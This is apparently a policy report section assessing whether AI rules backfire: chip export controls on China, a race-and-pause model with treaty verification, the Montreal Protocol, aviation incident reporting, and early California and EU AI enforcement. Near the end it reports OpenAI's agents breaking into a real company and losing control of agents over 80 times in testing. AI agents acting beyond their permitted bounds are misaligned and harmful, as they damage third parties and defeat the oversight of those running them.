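Export controls on AI chips are the best real-world test of whether restricting one group of developers helps or hinders it. The controls restrict Chinese developers, whom American officials trust least, so the worry here is that limits help the developers they restrict. Critics say the controls made China better at AI by forcing it to use chips more efficiently and to build its own.

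| Date | US decision |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Bars sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| January 2025 | Publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most countries but was never enforced |
| April to July 2025 | Stops sales of an even weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, then agrees to allow them |
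| December 2025 | Agrees to let selected Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200, with a 25% charge |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips abroad and formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule |

The H200 decision followed concern in Washington that the bans had pushed Chinese firms to develop their own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials hoped that selling these firms an older chip would slow that effort while still denying them the newest ones.

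The controls also led Chinese companies to rent chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the original rules did not prevent. Remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other restricted countries, access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip from 2022 (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Renting weakened the controls, but a company that rents chips it would otherwise have bought is no further ahead than it would have been without them.

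### Did scarcity make DeepSeek better?

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on only 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, with a final run costing less than $6m. H800s moved data between one another more slowly than the version that export controls kept China from buying. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code to work around the slower transfer, so the controls influenced the company's methods.

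With better chips, DeepSeek might have built models at least as good, because the same engineers could have used their efficient methods on more hardware. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes other ways for a lab with little computing power to keep up, including copying leaders' innovations and training on their models' outputs. Labs can do both without export controls.

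Switching to Huawei's chips delayed training of DeepSeek's next model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and the company still ran most of its services on Western hardware. When it released its V4 model, it had too little computing power to serve large numbers of customers, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has since said that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies trained their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If he is right, those models are weak evidence of what developers can achieve with scarce computing power.

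The chip export controls could have sped up AI everywhere by pushing DeepSeek to develop methods that save computing power. DeepSeek published many of these methods, and American developers with far more chips could use them. But American companies already had strong reasons to save computing power, and nobody has shown how much sooner the methods arrived because of the controls.

### More Chinese chips, but less computing power

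Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018, four years before the controls, so the controls did not start its chip programme. They probably did enlarge it, because Chinese companies that could not buy from Nvidia needed another supplier. But that would give China more capable AI sooner only if the extra chips Huawei made because of the controls provided more computing power than the foreign chips the controls kept out.

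Limits on some developers almost certainly do not hand the lead to less careful ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output that year will be equivalent to about 23 million. Huawei's main difficulty is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

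By 11 May 2026, US officials had licensed the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese companies, a mix of H200s and a similar AMD model, according to a congressional report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these licences alone covered at least as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. Companies had requested more than 3.4 million chips in the same applications, so officials held back about 2.5 million, equal to nearly three years of Huawei's current production. Companies may have requested more than they planned to buy, and approved chips do not always ship, but the difference is too large for these two possibilities to explain.

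The effect shows in the size of China's data centres. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its present capacity at about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that China has plenty of electricity, but that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity as Chinese chips.

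Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese developers are short of capital as well as chips, so the controls cannot account for the whole gap.

The long-term effect is less certain. If the controls help Chinese chipmakers catch up sooner by guaranteeing them customers, the United States will lose a way to restrain Chinese AI sooner. Whether the controls will have backfired depends on when AI becomes most dangerous. A delay in the 2020s would help a lot if that period came before China could make enough chips, but much less if it came later.

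Limits on training chips may also do little to stop China from gaining an industrial advantage through AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China can gain this advantage by using AI throughout its factories and collecting the data, which takes less computing power than training frontier models.

### The American lead

Estimates of the overall US lead over China mostly agree. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were on average seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The Institute for Progress estimates a lead of 6.5 months, and the AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months.

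The lead looks much smaller on a popular leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer. The best American model was 2.7% ahead there in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). But people comparing everyday answers may not notice a difference in dangerous abilities. A joint US and British assessment, which Heffernan also describes, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was well behind the newest American models at hacking.

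Chip controls and better security could give a careful leader more time. In Gan's model, the leader can pause for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what tighter chip controls might do, extends this to 13.4 months. Halving the rate of copying extends it to 15.2 months. Preventing copying through theft and distillation may therefore matter more than restricting chips further.

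### A limit that binds both countries

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 27% if both countries pause for one year and 29% if only the leader does. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. If both countries pause for two years, the chance falls to 7%, whereas a leader that paused alone for that long would have lost its lead. The 7% figure again assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere. If the follower stays dangerous until it finishes too, the chance with a two-year pause is 79%, so the agreement would also have to make the follower safer.

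Each country would still be tempted to cheat. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If a cheat has a 32% chance of being caught in time, its expected score is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for keeping the agreement. Any higher chance of being caught in time makes keeping the agreement the better choice.

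That is enough to deter a government that makes this calculation, but one that gets it wrong may still cheat, and a cheat would succeed 68% of the time. Neither country will spend more on inspections than it gains from the agreement. Gan's formulas imply that at the start of the pause, even with the most inspection either country would pay for, a cheat would still have about a 51% chance of success.

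Closely matched rivals need more monitoring. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Limits on chip sales could therefore make an agreement easier to keep, provided they did not make China refuse to sign one.

The agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors confirm it. That makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. In Gan's main example, both countries would keep the agreement for about 25 months instead of 19.

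Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are used for. Satellite images can help locate the chips. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity by measuring its cooling equipment in such images, without Huawei's permission. But images cannot show whether chips are training a new model or serving customers, and a country could hide smaller sites. The AI Futures Project's plan for a US-Chinese agreement has inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and allows training only in audited ones. The project also wants governments to develop devices that monitor the traffic between chips, because a state could tamper with software checks inside its own buildings.

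In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended using the existing US-Chinese dialogue on AI to prepare ways of verifying limits. Perhaps a quarter of China's AI computing power is in rented data centres abroad, so the two governments would also need countries such as Malaysia and Singapore to admit inspectors. The November 2026 export rule has started to provide some of the information inspectors would need, by requiring data centres to find out who owns the companies that rent their chips.

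## Where has outside pressure lowered risk, and what was different?

A treaty to slow AI would have to deal with cheating and with developers in countries that didn't join. In the 1980s governments faced the same two problems with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and largely solved both.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze their consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty bans.

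In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated what would have happened without regulation, assuming that production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. With regulation, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment.

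The Montreal Protocol's trade rules kept CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993, so a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) gives these restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership. Rich countries also paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' costs of switching. Producers could not loosen the limits by making more CFCs in 1988, because the limits were measured from a 1986 baseline. The Acid Rain Program later used an early baseline in the same way.

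The Montreal Protocol cut CFC production but also led to smuggling. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, so some of their factories went on making CFCs legally after rich countries had stopped, and smugglers passed new CFCs off as recycled. Industry estimates for the mid-1990s put the illegal trade at around 20,000 tonnes a year. The world had been making about a million tonnes a year before the treaty, so even if none of the smuggled CFCs would have been made otherwise, they offset only about 2% of the cut.

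A later breach was harder to detect from official reports, but scientists found it by measuring the air, which they could do without anyone's permission. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 world emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

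It also helped that the industry could sell substitutes. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Some of those substitutes, the HFCs, are strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut them too. But HFCs do almost no harm to ozone, and the CFCs they replaced trap even more heat.

### Rewarding pilots for owning up

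On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding about when it was safe to descend. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, though this protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in around two million reports.

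Denmark's experience suggests that protecting people who report incidents matters. In 2001 a new law required Danish air traffic controllers to report incidents, but made their reports confidential and normally protected them from punishment. According to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of the country's air traffic service, reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 in the year before the law to between 40 and 50 in the first year after it, and controllers filed 980 reports of all kinds. Flying had almost certainly not become three times as dangerous, so an official who judged the law by the number of reported incidents would have wrongly concluded that it had backfired.

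Airline travel has become far safer while these reporting systems have been in place. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) puts the worldwide risk of death at one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. Better engines, collision warnings and crash investigations also contributed, and nobody can say how much of the gain came from reporting.

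Reports reduce risk only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 times since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had passed close to each other there.

### How often do rules have the opposite effect?

Nobody seems to have taken a representative sample of safety or environmental rules and counted how many raised the risk they targeted. The closest counts either cover other kinds of intervention or use calculated effects rather than observed ones.

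In *When crime prevention harms* (2014), Brandon Welsh and Michael Rocque went through 15 systematic reviews covering 574 tests of crime prevention programmes. They found 22 harmful effects, just under 4% of the tests. One of the harmful programmes, Scared Straight, took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime.

Treaties fail more often, but usually by achieving little. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies for *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) and found that only treaties on trade and finance worked consistently. Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to make other treaties more effective, which fits the history of the Montreal Protocol's trade rules.

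Robert Hahn, Randall Lutter and Kip Viscusi reached a much higher figure in *Do Federal Regulations Reduce Mortality?* (2000). They calculated that more than half of 24 US rules would cause more deaths than they prevented, though the 24 rules together still saved lives. They assumed that every $15m of compliance costs leads to one death, because people with less money spend less on their health. Those deaths have nothing to do with the hazard each rule targets, so they are a side effect of the rule, not a backfire.

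People hear about reversals more often than these numbers suggest. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rules backfire, and writers retell half of those cases but only 5% of the others. Readers will see 20 reversals and 48 ordinary cases, and might conclude that 29% of rules backfire when the true figure is 4%. Some popular examples may not have happened. Economists named the "cobra effect" after a British bounty on snakes in colonial Delhi that supposedly led people to breed cobras, but historians have found little evidence for the story.

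There is also a bias toward undercounting reversals, because an agency whose programme did harm has little reason to publicise it. Two-thirds of the harmful results that Welsh and Rocque found came from unpublished studies, so reversals less striking than the famous ones may go uncounted.

### What the AI laws have produced

The AI laws are too new for anyone to calculate how many accidents they have prevented. So far they have mostly produced documents. Large American developers publish safety frameworks, as California's SB 53 requires, but most of them had done so before the law took effect in January 2026. The main change is that the state can now penalize a developer for breaking its own framework. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it, and the state has not announced any penalties under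 SB 53.

Outsiders cannot see how many incidents developers have reported to California. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and even the copies shared with legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The state will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. Confidentiality is not necessarily a flaw, since it helped in Denmark, but air traffic controllers there also had firm protection from punishment. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

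In late August 2026, within four weeks of gaining its enforcement powers, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks on compliance. The duty to publish had begun a year earlier, though companies with older models have until August 2027. Many companies had therefore not completed even this paperwork while nobody could fine them.

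The answers may change how companies test and guard their models, but the Commission has not published them or announced any fines. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Officials still depend on companies for news of accidents. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

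The clearest changes in practice came at OpenAI, which says it strengthened its safeguards after that attack (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). An accident prompted this work, and most of it began before any authority acted.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack and related incidents. The suit relies on two older parts of California law, public nuisance and unfair competition, and no court has ruled on the claims. Bonta is asking for court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, IBTimes UK reports in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000,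 which is trivial for the company, and an order to change how it tests models would matter far more.

The investigation has already revealed information that the reporting rules had not made public. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed. The state is now using that number against the company, so other developers might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. The aviation system avoids this problem by protecting people who admit honest mistakes, but it would not necessarily have protected OpenAI, because the state alleges that the company knew its test environment was flawed. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

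In September 2026 California also passed two laws on AI auditors. One requires auditors to register from 2029 and bars those whose financial or business ties would compromise their judgement. But neither law requires developers to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. Governor Newsom has since ordered officials to speed up the work and to consider placing outside verifiers inside AI companies.

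### Backfire as a lobbying argument

Opponents of early AI rules make a serious argument that AI changes so quickly that lawmakers may write the wrong practices into law, and companies may then spend their effort on those instead of on whatever turns out to be dangerous. Ziosi (2026) defends SB 53's approach in *Trust but Verify* but accepts that acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policies. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, went further, claiming that SB 53 would have developers preparing for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

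Germany's nuclear phase-out is a good precedent for these opponents to cite. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost to society at €3bn to €8bn a year, mostly because of deaths from air pollution. The policy did reduce the risk it targeted, a nuclear accident, but it probably left Germans less safe overall. A rule that kept useful AI out of hospitals could likewise reduce the risk it targets while leaving people less safe overall.

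There is little evidence that SB 53 itself backfired. Ten months after Newsom signed it, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, so at least one of the "hypothetical" risks was real. Nobody has shown that the law took staff away from more useful safety work. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the law could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies. Even if it does, that is not a backfire, because in most of the race models, having fewer competitors makes catastrophe less likely.

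In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the broader claim that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The paper rejects the assumptions that a technological lead lasts, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country more secure. Abiri argues that deregulation in the name of security makes every country less secure. This is also a claim that a policy backfires, so it needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that regulation backfires.

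Abiri argues that leads don't last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese AI from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a small gap in scores can still mean several months of progress. Epoch AI found that Chinese AI lagged by an average of seven months, though the value of that lead depends on what happens during it.

On speed, Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The review is good evidence against the idea that rules cripple an industry, but it doesn't show that they help one grow, as Abiri argues they often do. Abiri also predicts that deregulation "guarantees" the use of superhuman AI nobody can control, but no measured case supports this.

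By December 2026, no study had found that an AI safety rule either increased or reduced the danger from frontier models. Companies' positions on regulation also shift with events. OpenAI opposed California's stricter SB 1047 in 2024, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

### What the successes had in common

| | Montreal Protocol | US aviation reporting | AI rules in California and the EU |
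| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Every country | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Mainly large developers in California, all general-purpose models sold in the EU |
| Exemptions | Ten extra years for developing countries | No protection for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations | Two extra years in the EU for older models |
| Outside check | Air samples | Radar records and crash investigations | The EU can test models itself, while California relies mainly on what companies report |
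| Protection for people who report | None in the treaty | Anonymity and relief from most penalties | An anonymous inbox in the EU, legal protection for some employees in California |
| Alternative for those under the rule | Other chemicals | Safer procedures | Isolated test environments and better monitoring |

Neither success had every feature in full, and two cases are too few to prove which features mattered most. But the weak points are informative. CFC smugglers exploited the treaty's main exemption, and scientists discovered the secret CFC-11 production only because they had a source of information that producers did not control.

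AI officials have no equivalent of an air sample. A hidden training run leaves traces in chip sales and electricity use, but officials can learn little from these about what a model can do or how well its developer tests it. Reports from people inside the company therefore matter more than they did for ozone. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a new EU tool that lets them report violations and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Aviation goes further by also protecting people who report their own mistakes. An AI law could similarly protect an engineer who admits to misconfiguring a test, while leaving the company responsible for fixing the problem.

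Whether developers have an acceptable alternative depends on what a rule forbids. If a rule bans testing dangerous agents on poorly isolated networks, a company can build a better-isolated network for little money compared with what it spends on chips. A ban on building stronger models leaves the company no substitute that would earn as much, so it has much more reason to look for a way around the rule.
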